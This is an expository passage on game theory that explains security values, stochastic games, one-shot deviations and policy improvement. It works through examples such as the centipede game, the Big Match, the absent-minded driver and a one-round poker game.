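In a two-stage example, the player chooses Top or Bottom while the opponent chooses Left or Right. After Top and Left, they play matching pennies, and the player gets 6 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. Every other combination ends the game, and the player gets 1 after Bottom and Right and 0 otherwise. The matching-pennies stage has a security value of 3, and replacing that stage with its value gives this table for the first stage.

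| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

A player who chooses Top with probability 1/4 expects 3/4 against either column, and no mixture guarantees more, so the security value of the whole game is 3/4. The 3 in the top left cell is correct only if the player also randomises in the second stage. If the player always shows heads there, the opponent can hold the player to 0 in that stage. The top left cell then becomes 0, and no mixture in the first stage can guarantee more than 0.

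Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, built a theory of two-player zero-sum games on this reduction. In his games the players move among a finite number of states, and their choices determine both an immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, state his theorem in a form with a discount rate λ between 0 and 1. The table for a state has entries

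λ × (reward now) + (1 − λ) × (expected value of the next state),

and the values of the states are the only numbers for which each state's value equals the value of its own table. One can also read λ as the probability that the game stops after each stage.

Raising the entries of a table never lowers its value. A player who knows only a lower bound on the value of each continuation can therefore put these bounds in the cells, solve the table, and get a valid lower bound for the current position.

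In *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, Flesch and Solan (2022) prove a much more general version of the accumulation theorem, which covers any number of players and games that never end. They assign a number to every history of play and use these numbers as payoffs in a one-stage game at each history. They show that a player who plays well in each of these one-stage games plays well in the whole game. Their method extends work from 1998 by Martin and by Maitra and Sudderth on two-player zero-sum games. The numbers must be slightly below the security values in endless games, but can equal them in finite games.

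### One forecast or every opponent

Whether a strategy does "well enough at every branch" depends on how the opponents play. The phrase could mean that the strategy does well enough against the behaviour the player expects, or against every possible behaviour.

Suppose the player has a forecast τ of the opponents' strategies and plays a best response to τ from every position. At any position x, the player could switch to a security strategy, which earns at least the security value v(x) against anyone. If the forecast is right, the best response therefore earns at least v(x) from every position x, including the start.

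In the tree, suppose the player expects the opponent to be generous and pick 6 or 9 whenever it gets the second choice. The player's best response is to gamble on both sides, which would earn 6 after Left and 9 after Right, compared with security values of 4 and 5. If the opponent instead goes Left and picks 2, the player gets half of the 4 it could have guaranteed.

A guarantee requires one strategy whose continuation from every position meets the floor against all opponents. The theorem therefore requires that no opponent move, expected or not, lowers the floor. Having a good reply to each possible opponent is a weaker property and leads to the minmax value, which exceeds the security value in the three-player game of the previous section.

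Equilibrium payoffs count as forecasts. A Nash equilibrium gives each player at least their security value. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, so it gives each player at least their security value in each one. The same holds for the minmax value.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium need not give each player at least its security value in subgames that play does not reach. In the small game of the first section, player 1 would get only 1 by carrying out its threat to pick (1, 0) over (2, 10), which is less than its security value of 2 in that subgame.

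Flesch and Solan call a set of strategies minmax acceptable if it gives every player at least that player's minmax value in every subgame. They show that one can build such strategies, up to an arbitrarily small error, without first finding an equilibrium of the whole game. At each history, the players use an equilibrium of a one-stage game whose payoffs are the minmax values of the subgames that could come next. A player might still gain by deviating, because the actual payoffs in those subgames can be higher than the minmax values.

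The construction answers Simon's 2016 question of whether all three players can have a strictly positive minmax value in a three-player game whose payoffs always sum to zero. They cannot, because minmax acceptable strategies would then give each player a positive payoff, and the total would exceed zero. In a finite game, this already follows from the existence of a Nash equilibrium.

A subgame-perfect strategy still need not guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff. The Aumann–Maschler game has a single stage, so its only equilibrium is subgame-perfect, but each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees less than the equilibrium payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, a subgame-perfect strategy is a security strategy in every subgame.

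### One-shot deviations and policy improvement

By the one-shot deviation principle, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can raise their payoff from any information set on by changing only their move there. If no such single change helps, no combination of them does. Suppose two players choose between A and B in each of three stages and see the choices made in earlier stages. Each player has one information set in the first stage, 4 in the second and 16 in the third, for a total of 21, and so has 2²¹ pure strategies, or about two million. The principle reduces the check to 21 single changes for each player.

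The identity proves the one-shot deviation principle for finite games. Let the floor w(x) be the player's expected payoff from x if everyone follows the proposed strategies. The floor equals the payoff at every end of the game, and the moves of opponents who follow the proposal leave it unchanged on average. A player who deviates at one position and then returns to the proposed strategy benefits by the one-step gain at that position. If no single deviation raises the player's expected payoff, every one-step gain is zero or negative, so their sum is too, however many times the player deviates. The accumulation theorem uses the same sum with the opposite sign. It also lets the opponents play any strategy, while the one-shot deviation principle holds their strategies fixed.

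If some one-step gains are positive, the player can improve by taking them. In 1960, Ronald Howard based policy iteration on this idea. It is a method for Markov decision processes, which are problems with one decision-maker and chance, and where strategies are called policies. The method first calculates what the current policy is worth from each state. In each state, it then switches to the action that would be best if the player followed the old policy afterwards. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. With the old policy's values as floors, the new policy never has a negative one-step gain, so it is at least as good from every state.

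Suppose the player in the tree expects the opponent to go Left or Right with equal probability. If it gambles after Left, it expects the opponent to pick 6 with probability 0.6, and if it gambles after Right, it expects 4 or 9 with equal probability. Taking the sure payoffs earns 4.5 on average. Gambling earns an average of 4.4 instead of 4 after Left and 6.5 instead of 5 after Right, so policy improvement changes both moves. The one-step gains are 0.4 and 1.5, and each applies in half of the plays, so the new policy earns 4.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.45. But it guarantees only 2, while the old policy guaranteed 4. This can happen because policy improvement models the opponent as a chance event with known probabilities and maximizes the expected payoff under that forecast, without regard to the guarantee.

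Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used the identity to compare any two policies, whether or not one improves on the other. The advantage of an action is how much the player gains by taking it once and then following the old policy. Their result, now known as the performance difference lemma, is that the new policy's value minus the old policy's value equals the expected sum of the advantages along the path of the new policy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves the lemma for a fixed number of steps by swapping one policy for the other a step at a time. Consecutive versions differ at only one step, and the differences in their values add up to the whole gap.

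The lemma adds to policy improvement by giving the exact size of the gain and showing that the advantages that matter are those in the states the new policy visits. For example, suppose there are three rooms in a row. In each room the player can leave with 1 or go on, and going on from the third room yields 8. The old policy always leaves, so it is worth 1 from every room. Going on has an advantage of 0 in the first two rooms, because the player would leave with 1 from the next room anyway, and an advantage of 7 in the third. A policy of always going on earns 8, which is 7 more than the old policy and matches the sum of the advantages, 0 + 0 + 7. But the old policy never reaches the third room, so a player who measured advantages only in the rooms that policy visits would find no reason to change.

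Kakade and Langford illustrate this problem with a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. They calculate that in a chain of length 50, a player choosing at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. They therefore assume that the learner can begin some of its practice in states it would rarely reach by itself.

When the player only has estimates of the old policy's values, picking the actions that look best can produce a worse policy. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one now, and scale values to lie between 0 and the largest reward R. If the estimates are wrong by at most ε, the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), because each step can lose 2γε and the effective number of steps is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1% of R, the possible loss is 1.98R, which is more than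 the whole range of values, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Their remedy is to follow the new policy with a small probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. If the new policy's average advantage A over the states the old policy visits is positive, choosing α = (1 − γ)A/4R improves performance by at least A²/8R. The new policy doesn't have to be better in every state, because a small α keeps the states the player visits close to those where it measured the advantages.

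When the opponent can adapt, the player has to use security values or the guarantees of a particular strategy, because the old policy may earn less than its value against a forecast. Howard's method still has a counterpart in such games. According to Attia and Oliu-Barton, Hoffman and Karp adapted his tools in the 1960s to a class of two-player zero-sum stochastic games.

### Gifts and how a player may spend them

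The table shows what each of the player's four pure strategies in the Left/Right tree guarantees from the start and from the two positions where the player may have to move.

| After Left | After Right | Guarantee from the start | Guarantee after Left | Guarantee after Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 4 | take 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| take 4 | gamble | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| gamble | take 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| gamble | gamble | 2 | 2 | 4 |

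The first two are both security strategies, but only the first is a subgame-maxmin strategy. The second gambles after Right, which guarantees only 4 in a position worth 5. It still guarantees 4 from the start, because an opponent who goes Right has already given up the one unit that the player then risks.

If the floors are security values, the second strategy fails the theorem's check, because the player's own move lowers the floor from 5 to 4. It passes if the floor after Right is set to 4 instead. A lower floor at a position gives the player more freedom there, and it does not reduce the guarantee at the start as long as the floor is at least 4.

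The opponent's mistake of moving right raises the player's floor, the payoff it can guarantee, from 4 to 5. This increase of 1 is called a gift. If the player then gambles, its floor falls back to 4. The opponent then picks either 4, which is its best choice, or 9, which is a further gift of 5, and the number it picks is the player's payoff.

More generally, take security values as floors in a finite game where players move one at a time. An opponent's move never lowers the player's security value, the player's own move never raises it, and a chance move leaves it unchanged on average. By the identity,

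expected payoff = security value + expected gifts − expected amount given up by the player's own moves.

A subgame-maxmin strategy never lowers the player's guaranteed value, so it keeps every gift. A player who wants to exploit a weak opponent can instead risk the gifts already received and still guarantee the starting value. Over many rounds of the same game, the player has to decide when to save gifts and when to risk them.

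A player cannot safely gamble with a gain from a chance move as it can with a gift from the opponent. If a fair coin decides between Left and Right, the starting value is 4.5. Gambling after Right still guarantees 4 there, so the player now guarantees only 4 on each side and 4 from the start, which is half a unit less. The same gamble was safe when the opponent chose Right, but it is unsafe when the coin does, because the starting value of 4.5 already includes the chance of reaching the position worth 5.

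The standard linear program for two-player zero-sum games maximises only the guarantee at the start, so it can produce a strategy that needlessly gives up gains after an opponent's mistake. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) says that a player who follows the resulting strategy "will gladly give back any 'gift'" from the opponent. In the paper's smallest example, the opponent can end play at 0 or hand the move to the player, who then chooses between 0 and 1. Choosing 0 is consistent with the game's value of 0, so the program's solution may include that choice, although the player could take 1.

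This kind of strategy violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* quotes in its original form. The principle requires that, whatever the first decisions were, the remaining decisions be optimal for the resulting state. Subgame-maxmin strategies satisfy it, but other security strategies may not. If all past moves are public, backward induction produces subgame-maxmin strategies.

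Even a subgame-maxmin strategy can miss chances to gain from an opponent's mistakes, because it doesn't account for where those mistakes are likely. In another of Miltersen and Sørensen's examples, the player can take 0 or let the opponent choose whether the player gets 0 or 1. Both moves guarantee 0, but only the second can earn more.

They also describe a game in which Up and Down both guarantee 0, and an opponent's mistake gives the player 1 after Up and 2 after Down. If the player always chose Down, an opponent who expected it could concentrate on avoiding the mistake there. They favour a refinement of equilibrium called proper equilibrium, which assumes that opponents make larger mistakes much less often than smaller ones. It has the player choose Up with probability 2/3 and Down with probability 1/3, so the opponent loses 2/3 on average whether it would make its mistake after Up or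 after Down. In tic-tac-toe, which is a draw with best play, the same method has the player open in the middle square with probability only 1/13.

### The centipede game

In the tree, the player who gambled after Right risked a unit that the opponent had just given away. In a centipede game, the player must take a risk before receiving anything. Two players alternate, and at each turn the mover can take, which ends the game, or pass. In a short version, player 1 can take at (1, 0), then player 2 at (0, 2), then player 1 at (3, 1). If player 1 passes at that last turn, the game ends at (2, 4).

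| Turn | Who moves | Payoffs if the mover takes | Player 1's security value | Player 2's security value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Player 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Player 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Third | Player 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |

In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players take whenever they can. At the end, player 1 would take and get 3 rather than pass and get 2. Player 2 therefore prefers taking 2 to passing and getting 1, so player 1 prefers taking 1 to passing and getting 0. Each player earns its security value, as the theorem implies.

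If player 1 passes at the first turn, its guarantee drops from 1 to 0, because player 2 can take at once. No earlier gift covers the 1 that player 1 risks. If player 2 also passes, which player 1 cannot force, player 1's guarantee rises from 0 to 3. Player 1 can then take at the third turn for a final payoff of 1 − 1 + 3 = 3.

Whether a player should pass depends on what they expect the other to do. If player 2 passes with probability q, player 1 earns 3q on average by passing first and taking at the third turn, which is more than the sure 1 from taking immediately when q is above 1/3. If player 2 expects player 1 to pass at the third turn with probability r, passing earns player 2 an average of 1 + 3r, which is more than the 2 from taking when r is above 1/3. Most people in laboratory versions of the game pass at their first opportunity, so it can be sensible to expect the other player to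 pass, but player 1's guarantee from passing is still 0.

"Mistake" describes player 2's pass in the centipede game less well than it described the opponent's move in the tree. In a two-player zero-sum game, a move that raises one player's guarantee lowers the other's by the same amount. In the centipede game, player 1's first pass lowers its own guarantee by 1 and raises player 2's by 2, and player 2's pass then lowers its own by 1 and raises player 1's by 3. Together, the two passes raise the amount player 1 can secure from 1 to 3 and the amount player 2 can secure from 0 to 1.

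## Two premises: the game ends and the player remembers

The accumulation theorem assumes a finite game, because its proof starts from the last moves and works back. Testing a strategy one move at a time also assumes that the player can change one move without changing its others, which a forgetful player may be unable to do. Very small games show what goes wrong when either assumption fails.

### Always one more stage

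Suppose a single player can stop at any stage n = 1, 2, 3, .... Stopping at stage n pays 1 − 1/n, and never stopping pays 0. The player can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, but no strategy earns exactly 1, so the maximum in the definition of the security value does not exist. In endless games the security value has to mean the smallest number that no guarantee exceeds, which here is 1 at every stage.

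Continuing moves the player from one position worth 1 to another, so its one-step gain is zero. Stopping at stage n gives up 1/n. A player who refuses to give anything up will therefore continue forever and receive 0. A floor of 1 at every stage passes all the tests on moves. It would fail the test at the end of the game, which requires that the floor not exceed the payoff, but this play never ends.

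In *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*, Gimbert and Kelmendi (2018) call a strategy locally optimal if it uses only moves that preserve the value. Every optimal strategy is locally optimal, but the converse need not hold.

Dubins and Savage identified the missing condition in their 1965 work on gambling. They called a strategy thrifty if it never gives up value, and equalizing if the player eventually collects the value it has preserved. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) states that, in problems with one decision-maker, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is both. In the stopping game, continuing forever is thrifty but not equalizing, and stopping at stage 100 is equalizing but not thrifty. No strategy is both, so none is optimal. In a finite game every strategy is equalizing, because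 the value of a final position is its payoff. The same is true of some endless problems, and *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) studies one in which a thrifty strategy is therefore optimal.

A player who accepts a small loss can get within any ε > 0 of the value. For example, stopping at stage 100 earns 0.99.

### Discounting and continuity at infinity

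Discounting repairs the argument without any such compromise. Let the player collect a reward r at each stage, and let a reward t stages away count d^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor d is below 1. Suppose that at every stage the strategy falls short of the floor by at most e, so that on average, whatever the opponents do,

r + d × (floor of the next position) ≥ (current floor) − e.

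Applying this inequality at every stage in turn gives a total shortfall of at most

e + de + d²e + … = e/(1 − d).

With d = 0.9 the player loses at most 10e over the infinite game, and with d = 0.99 at most 100e. After n stages, the floor of the position reached is multiplied by d^n, so if the floors are bounded, the value the player has yet to collect tends to zero as n grows.

If the final payoff in the stopping game shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for each stage of waiting, the player no longer gains by continuing at stage 4. At that stage, stopping gives 0.75, while waiting to stop at stage 5 is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The best plan is to stop at stage 4, which is worth about 0.55 from the start.

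Discounting of bounded rewards is a special case of continuity at infinity. A game has this property if any two plays that agree for the first n stages have payoffs within some distance c(n) of each other, where c(n) goes to 0 as n grows. If the floors are the security values and no move lowers them on average, then after n stages the expected security value is still at least the starting one, and the final payoff can be at most c(n) below the security value of the position reached. The strategy therefore guarantees the starting value minus c(n) for every n, and so guarantees the starting value. The stopping game violates the condition, since two plays can agree for a million stages and still have payoffs of almost 1 and 0.

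The one-shot deviation principle also needs this condition. If the payoffs are reversed, so that never stopping gives 1 and stopping at any stage gives 0, a player who plans to stop at every stage gains nothing by continuing any finite number of times and then stopping. The player gains only by continuing at every stage, which takes infinitely many changes to the plan.

### The Big Match

The stopping game has no opponent, and its player can get within ε of the value by picking a late stage. Against an opponent, picking a stage in advance may be worthless. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman describe it in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* as arguably the most basic model of the trade-off between short-term and long-term considerations.

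Every day the opponent chooses 0 or 1 and the player simultaneously predicts the choice, earning a point if the prediction is correct. The game goes on as long as the player predicts 0. The first time the player predicts 1, that day's score repeats every day from then on, whether it is one point for a correct prediction or zero for a wrong one. The player wants a high average number of points per day.

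An opponent who tosses a fair coin every day limits the player to an expected half point a day, whatever the player does. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) shows that the opponent cannot do better. The player can reply by predicting 0 until the first day on which the opponent's strategy chooses 1 with probability above 1/2, and predicting 1 on that day. This earns an expected payoff of at least 1/2 every day. So the minmax value is 1/2, but the reply requires knowing the opponent's strategy.

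If the player discounts future payoffs, a simple strategy guarantees 1/2 without that knowledge. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, and payoffs scaled so that a point every day is worth 1, today counts for 0.1 and the future for 0.9. Replacing the rest of the game with its value of 1/2 gives this table.

| | Opponent chooses 1 | Opponent chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Predict 1 | 1 | 0 |

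Predicting 1 with probability 1/11 earns 1/2 against either choice. With d = 0.99 the probability is 1/101, and it keeps falling as the player becomes more patient. When only the long-run average matters, today's point does not count, and both entries in the top row become 1/2. A player who then predicts 1 with probability p guarantees only (1 − p)/2, so the player must predict 0 for certain to preserve the value.

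But a player who always predicts 0 gets a payoff of 0 against an opponent who always chooses 1, even though the floor stays at 1/2 every day.

Predicting 1 with a fixed positive probability each day is no better. Against an opponent who always chooses 0, the player sooner or later predicts 1, is wrong, and gets nothing from then on. Letting the probability depend on the date does not help either. If the chance that the player ever predicts 1 is 100%, the opponent can always choose 0. Otherwise, the opponent can choose 0 until the chance that the player will still predict 1 is tiny, and then choose 1 forever. Either way, the player's long-run average is close to 0.

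### A strategy that keeps score

Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 that the player can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 by basing its predictions on the opponent's past choices. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a version with a full proof. The player keeps a score k that starts at some whole number M, goes up by 1 whenever the opponent chooses 0, and goes down by 1 whenever the opponent chooses 1. Each day the player predicts 1 with probability 1/(k + 1)².

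The player's score rises when the opponent chooses 0 and falls when the opponent chooses 1. The lower the score, the more likely the player is to predict 1, and at a score of 0 it does so for certain. Suppose M = 9 and the opponent always chooses 1. If the player has not already predicted 1, the score reaches 0 after nine days, and on the tenth day the player predicts 1 and wins a point a day forever.

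Renault's proof amounts to using a floor of k/(2(k + 1)), which is always below 1/2. At k = 9 the floor is 0.45 and the player predicts 1 with probability 1/100. If the opponent chooses 1, the player wins forever with probability 1/100 and otherwise moves to k = 8, where the floor is 4/9, so the average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 4/9 = 0.45. If the opponent chooses 0, the player loses forever with probability 1/100 and otherwise moves to k = 10, where the floor is 5/11, so the average is again 0.99 × 5/11 = 0.45. The same calculation works at every score, so neither choice changes the floor on average.

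Always predicting 0 also kept its floor steady, but here the player collects what the floor promises. If it never predicts 1, the score has never fallen below 0, so the opponent has chosen 1 at most M times more often than 0. The player has then been right on about half the days or more. Over T days the strategy guarantees an average of at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

With M = 9 and 1,000 days, the guarantee is 0.4455. A larger M gives a better long-run guarantee but takes longer to reach it.

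No strategy guarantees exactly 1/2. If a strategy ever predicts 1 with positive probability, the opponent can toss fair coins until play reaches a history where this happens, choose 0 there, and then go back to tossing coins. This holds the player below 1/2 on average. A strategy that never predicts 1 gets 0 against an opponent who always chooses 1.

### One strategy for every long horizon

A player who knows when the Big Match will end doesn't need to keep a score. With m days left, predicting 1 with probability 1/(m + 1) guarantees 1/2. It is harder to find one strategy that does well whether the game lasts a thousand days or a million.

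A two-player zero-sum game has uniform value v if, for every ε above zero, each player has a single strategy that guarantees v to within ε in all sufficiently long games, whatever the other player does. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that every such game with finitely many states and moves has a uniform value, and that the same strategies also work when players discount future payoffs, provided they are patient enough.

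In their construction, as Renault presents it, the player plays at each stage the strategy that would be optimal if it discounted the future at some rate. It then adjusts the rate, becoming more patient after high payoffs and putting more weight on immediate rewards after low ones, much as the player of the Big Match becomes more likely to predict 1 after a bad run. The floor is the discounted value of the current state at the current rate, minus a small correction that depends on the rate, and it never falls on average.

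Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, extends this to players who do not know exactly how much they care about the future. He considers all evaluations that are weighted averages of the stage payoffs, with weights that never increase over time. Such evaluations make the game continuous at infinity, because the total weight of the distant future goes to 0. He shows that, for any finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game and any ε, one can assign every evaluation a strategy within ε of optimal so that a small change in the evaluation changes the strategy only slightly. For one known evaluation, the player needs only the date and the current state. To do nearly as well for a range of similar evaluations, the player may have to remember the history, because a run of payoffs that is good under some of them can be bad under others.

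Neyman's paper on the Big Match shows how much the guarantee depends on what "long run" means. He considers evaluations that do not change if every payoff moves by one day. An ordinary long-run average has this property, but so does an average over long blocks of days that make up a vanishing share of all days. An opponent can choose 0 on nearly all days, so that predicting 1 is nearly always wrong, and choose 1 in blocks that count, so that predicting 0 earns nothing there. Neyman constructs one such evaluation, known to both players in advance, under which the player can guarantee nothing above 0. The opponent still cannot guarantee holding the player below 1/2, so the security value and the minmax value differ even though the game has only two players with opposed interests. By mixing evaluations, he can make the security value any number from 0 to 1/2.

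### Near-optimal play from every history

The uniform value concerns play from the start with average or discounted payoffs. Flesch and Solan give a shorter proof of a 2015 theorem by Mashiah-Yaakovi that covers every subgame and a much wider class of payoffs. Any number of players move simultaneously at each stage, choosing from finitely many moves, and everyone sees the result. There are finitely or countably many states. A player's payoff can be any bounded function of the whole endless play that is Borel-measurable, a mild technical condition that ensures expected payoffs exist. For every ε above zero, each player has a subgame ε-maxmin strategy, which guarantees at least the security value minus ε from every history.

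The proof uses the one-stage games described in the previous section. Write v(h) for the player's security value after history h, and D(h) for the number assigned to h. The payoff in each one-stage game is the expected value of D at the next history, and D has the following properties:

- D(h) lies between v(h) − ε and v(h).
- The player's security value in the one-stage game at h is at least D(h).
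- A player who earns at least the security value of the one-stage game at every history earns at least that much, on average, in the whole game.

The player solves the one-stage game at each history and uses its security strategy there. The properties then give

payoff from h ≥ security value of the one-stage game at h ≥ D(h) ≥ v(h) − ε.

The error does not grow with the number of stages, because the player gives up ε only once, when it replaces v with D, and loses nothing relative to D at later moves. If it lost a fixed amount at every stage, as the error bound for finite games allows, the total loss in an endless game would have no limit.

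Suppose D is 0.99 at every stage of the stopping game that the player reaches without stopping. Before stage 100, stopping yields less than 0.99, so the player continues. At stage 100 the two moves tie, and from stage 101 on stopping yields more than 0.99, so the player stops at stage 100 or 101. If D were the true value of 1, continuing would look better at every stage. The player must also get the full value of the one-stage game, because a player who only kept D from falling could continue forever with D at 0.99.

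Finding a suitable D is the hard part. Mertens and Neyman's floor for average payoffs is an explicit example. This approach does not work with ε = 0, even for average payoffs in two-player zero-sum games.

Gimbert and Kelmendi reach the same kind of guarantee by restarting a strategy during play. Their games have two players with opposed interests, one mover at a time, finitely many states, and payoffs that do not change when the first move of a play is deleted. The player starts with a strategy that is within ε of optimal from the beginning and never gives up value. Such a strategy may still do badly after an opponent's mistake. If the player reaches a history from which the strategy would fall more than 2ε short of optimal, the player forgets the past and restarts the strategy from the current state. They prove that, with probability 1, the player restarts only finitely many times, so play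 eventually follows a single run of the strategy, whose guarantee then applies.

### How much memory the Big Match takes

The score in the Big Match can grow without limit, so the player needs unlimited memory to keep track of it. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) reports that neither a strategy that uses only the date nor one with a fixed number of memory states comes close to 1/2. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) proves that a strategy combining the two guarantees nothing above 0 if the opponent can see the memory, however many memory states the player has.

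Hansen and colleagues showed, however, that if the player keeps the memory private, the date and a single bit are enough to come within any ε of 1/2. In *The Big Match in Small Space*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016) construct strategies that don't use the date and whose memory over T stages grows only in proportion to log log T. For a million stages, log log T is between 4 and 5.

### The absent-minded driver

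In these variants the player forgets the details of past play but knows that time has passed. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) calls this forgetfulness and distinguishes it from absent-mindedness, in which a player cannot tell whether it has already made a decision. Perfect recall excludes both.

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A driver passes up to two motorway junctions. Exiting at the first gives a payoff of 0, exiting at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. The junctions look the same, and the driver can't remember passing the first. Both junctions therefore lie in one information set, and a single trip can pass through it twice.

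Before setting out, the driver can plan to exit, which gives 0, or to continue, which gives 1. So a driver who has to follow a fixed rule should always continue. On arriving at a junction, a driver with this plan reasons that it will pass both junctions, so it is equally likely to be at either. Exiting seems to give 0 or 4 with equal chance, an average of 2, which is better than the 1 from continuing. But a driver who acts on this reasoning exits at the first junction and gets 0.

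Compared with continuing at both junctions, exiting at the second gains 3 and exiting at the first loses 1. The driver's mistake is to average these two numbers, as if either could occur. By the performance difference lemma, the change in payoff is the sum of the gains along the new plan's path. Under the plan to exit, that path ends at the first junction, so the payoff falls from 1 to 0. A driver who remembered passing the first junction could exit only at the second and earn 4.

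The driver can do better by randomising at each junction. Continuing with probability p pays

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin once before the trip and following the result at both junctions would not help, because it only averages the payoffs 0 and 1. In the game where two partners had to name the same side of a coin, drawing one plan in advance was better than separate coin flips. Here separate flips are better, so without perfect recall neither kind of randomisation can always replace the other.

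### What the driver should believe at a junction

Randomising does not remove the conflict between planning and acting by itself. Suppose the plan is to continue with probability 2/3. The driver then meets the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three out of five junction visits are to the first. If the driver takes 3/5 as the probability of being at the first junction, and chooses a new probability q for this junction and any later one, the expected payoff is

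3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

This is highest at q = 1/3. The driver seems to have a reason to exit more often than planned, although that plan yields only 1 per trip.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept the probability of 3/5 but reject the calculation. A driver at one junction decides only what to do there and must take its behaviour at the other junction as given. If the driver continues now, it either reaches the second junction, which is worth 2 under the plan, or drives past the second junction for 1. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Exiting now also earns 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, so the driver has no reason to change the plan.

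Another reply rejects the probability. The driver knew from the outset that it would reach a junction, so reaching one gives it no new information and cannot change the chances of the different trips. If the driver's choice now also settles what it does at the other junction, the expected payoff is still 4q − 3q², and the best probability of continuing is still 2/3. Gilboa (1997) replaces the driver with two agents, each of whom handles one junction without knowing which. If both must behave alike, continuing with probability 2/3 is again their equilibrium. If they could differ, one could always exit and the other always continue, for an average payoff of 2. The driver seemed able to get the same payoff by exiting, but cannot because the same rule applies at both junctions.

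Some writers doubt that there is a paradox. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) separates the story, which contains no contradiction, from the attempt to model it with an information set that a single play crosses twice. *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux* (2017) argues that the driver should not be able to see the situation differently on arrival and should have only a probabilistic choice at each junction.

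The reply of Aumann, Hart and Perry seems the most useful for checking a plan, because it still compares single moves and the best plan passes the comparison. But worse plans can pass it too. In a version of the game where exiting at the first junction pays 1, exiting at the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2, a driver who always exits is certain to be at the first junction. Continuing there would lead to an exit at the second, for 0, so the plan passes the check, yet always continuing pays twice as much. In a finite game with perfect recall, the one-shot deviation principle rules this out.

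The payoff of a plan in this second example is 1 − p + 2p², which starts at 1, dips, and rises to 2. A small increase in p from 0 lowers the payoff, so the driver has to compare whole plans. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that the difficulty is general. Choosing the best plan for a player with imperfect recall means maximising a polynomial in the probabilities of its moves, and any such maximisation problem can be turned into a decision problem with imperfect recall.

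## Security levels recomputed in the middle of a game with hidden information

When everyone sees all past moves, a player can secure the value of the whole game by securing the value of every position that play reaches. A card player cannot do this directly, because they know only their information set and not their position, but they can work out what they can guarantee from that information set. But a strategy that guarantees as much as possible at every information set may guarantee less than the value of the game from the start, and a security strategy for the whole game may guarantee less than is possible at some information sets.

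### The conditional security level

Suppose a player with perfect recall finds itself at information set I. It remembers its own moves, so only the behaviour of chance and the other players determines how likely each position in I is. The guarantee of a strategy σ conditional on I is the lowest expected payoff that σ can yield once play has reached I, over all behaviour of the others that could have led there. The conditional security level of I is the highest such guarantee:

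m(I) = max over σ of min over τ of E[payoff | play reaches I].

Here τ runs over the strategies of the others that reach I with positive probability, and σ over the player's strategies that do not steer away from I. The worst case covers the others' moves both before and after I, while chance moves keep their known probabilities. If I is a single position that starts a subgame, m(I) is the security value of that position.

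### Ponssard's poker game

Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, used a one-round poker game to show that a security strategy need not meet these levels. Chance deals player 1 a High or a Low card with equal probability, and player 2 does not see it. Player 1 can drop, which ends the game with a payoff of 0, or make a small or a large raise. After a raise, player 2 can drop or call. The table lists what player 2 pays player 1.

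| | Player 2 drops | Player 2 calls a High card | Player 2 calls a Low card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small raise | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Large raise | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Player 1's optimal strategy is to make the large raise with every High card and with two-thirds of the Low cards, and to drop otherwise. It therefore raises in 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of all hands, and when it raises, it holds a High card with probability (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5. Player 2 then loses an average of 3/5 × 3 − 2/5 × 2 = 1 by calling, the same as by dropping. So player 1 earns 5/6 × 1 = 5/6 per hand whatever player 2 does.

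Player 2 can hold player 1 to 5/6 by dropping two-thirds of the time after a large raise and calling one-third of the time. Player 1 then earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3 from a large raise with High and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 with Low, an average of 5/6. Player 2 must also keep player 1 from earning more from a small raise with either card, and can do this by calling small raises between half and two-thirds of the time. The value of the game is therefore 5/6.

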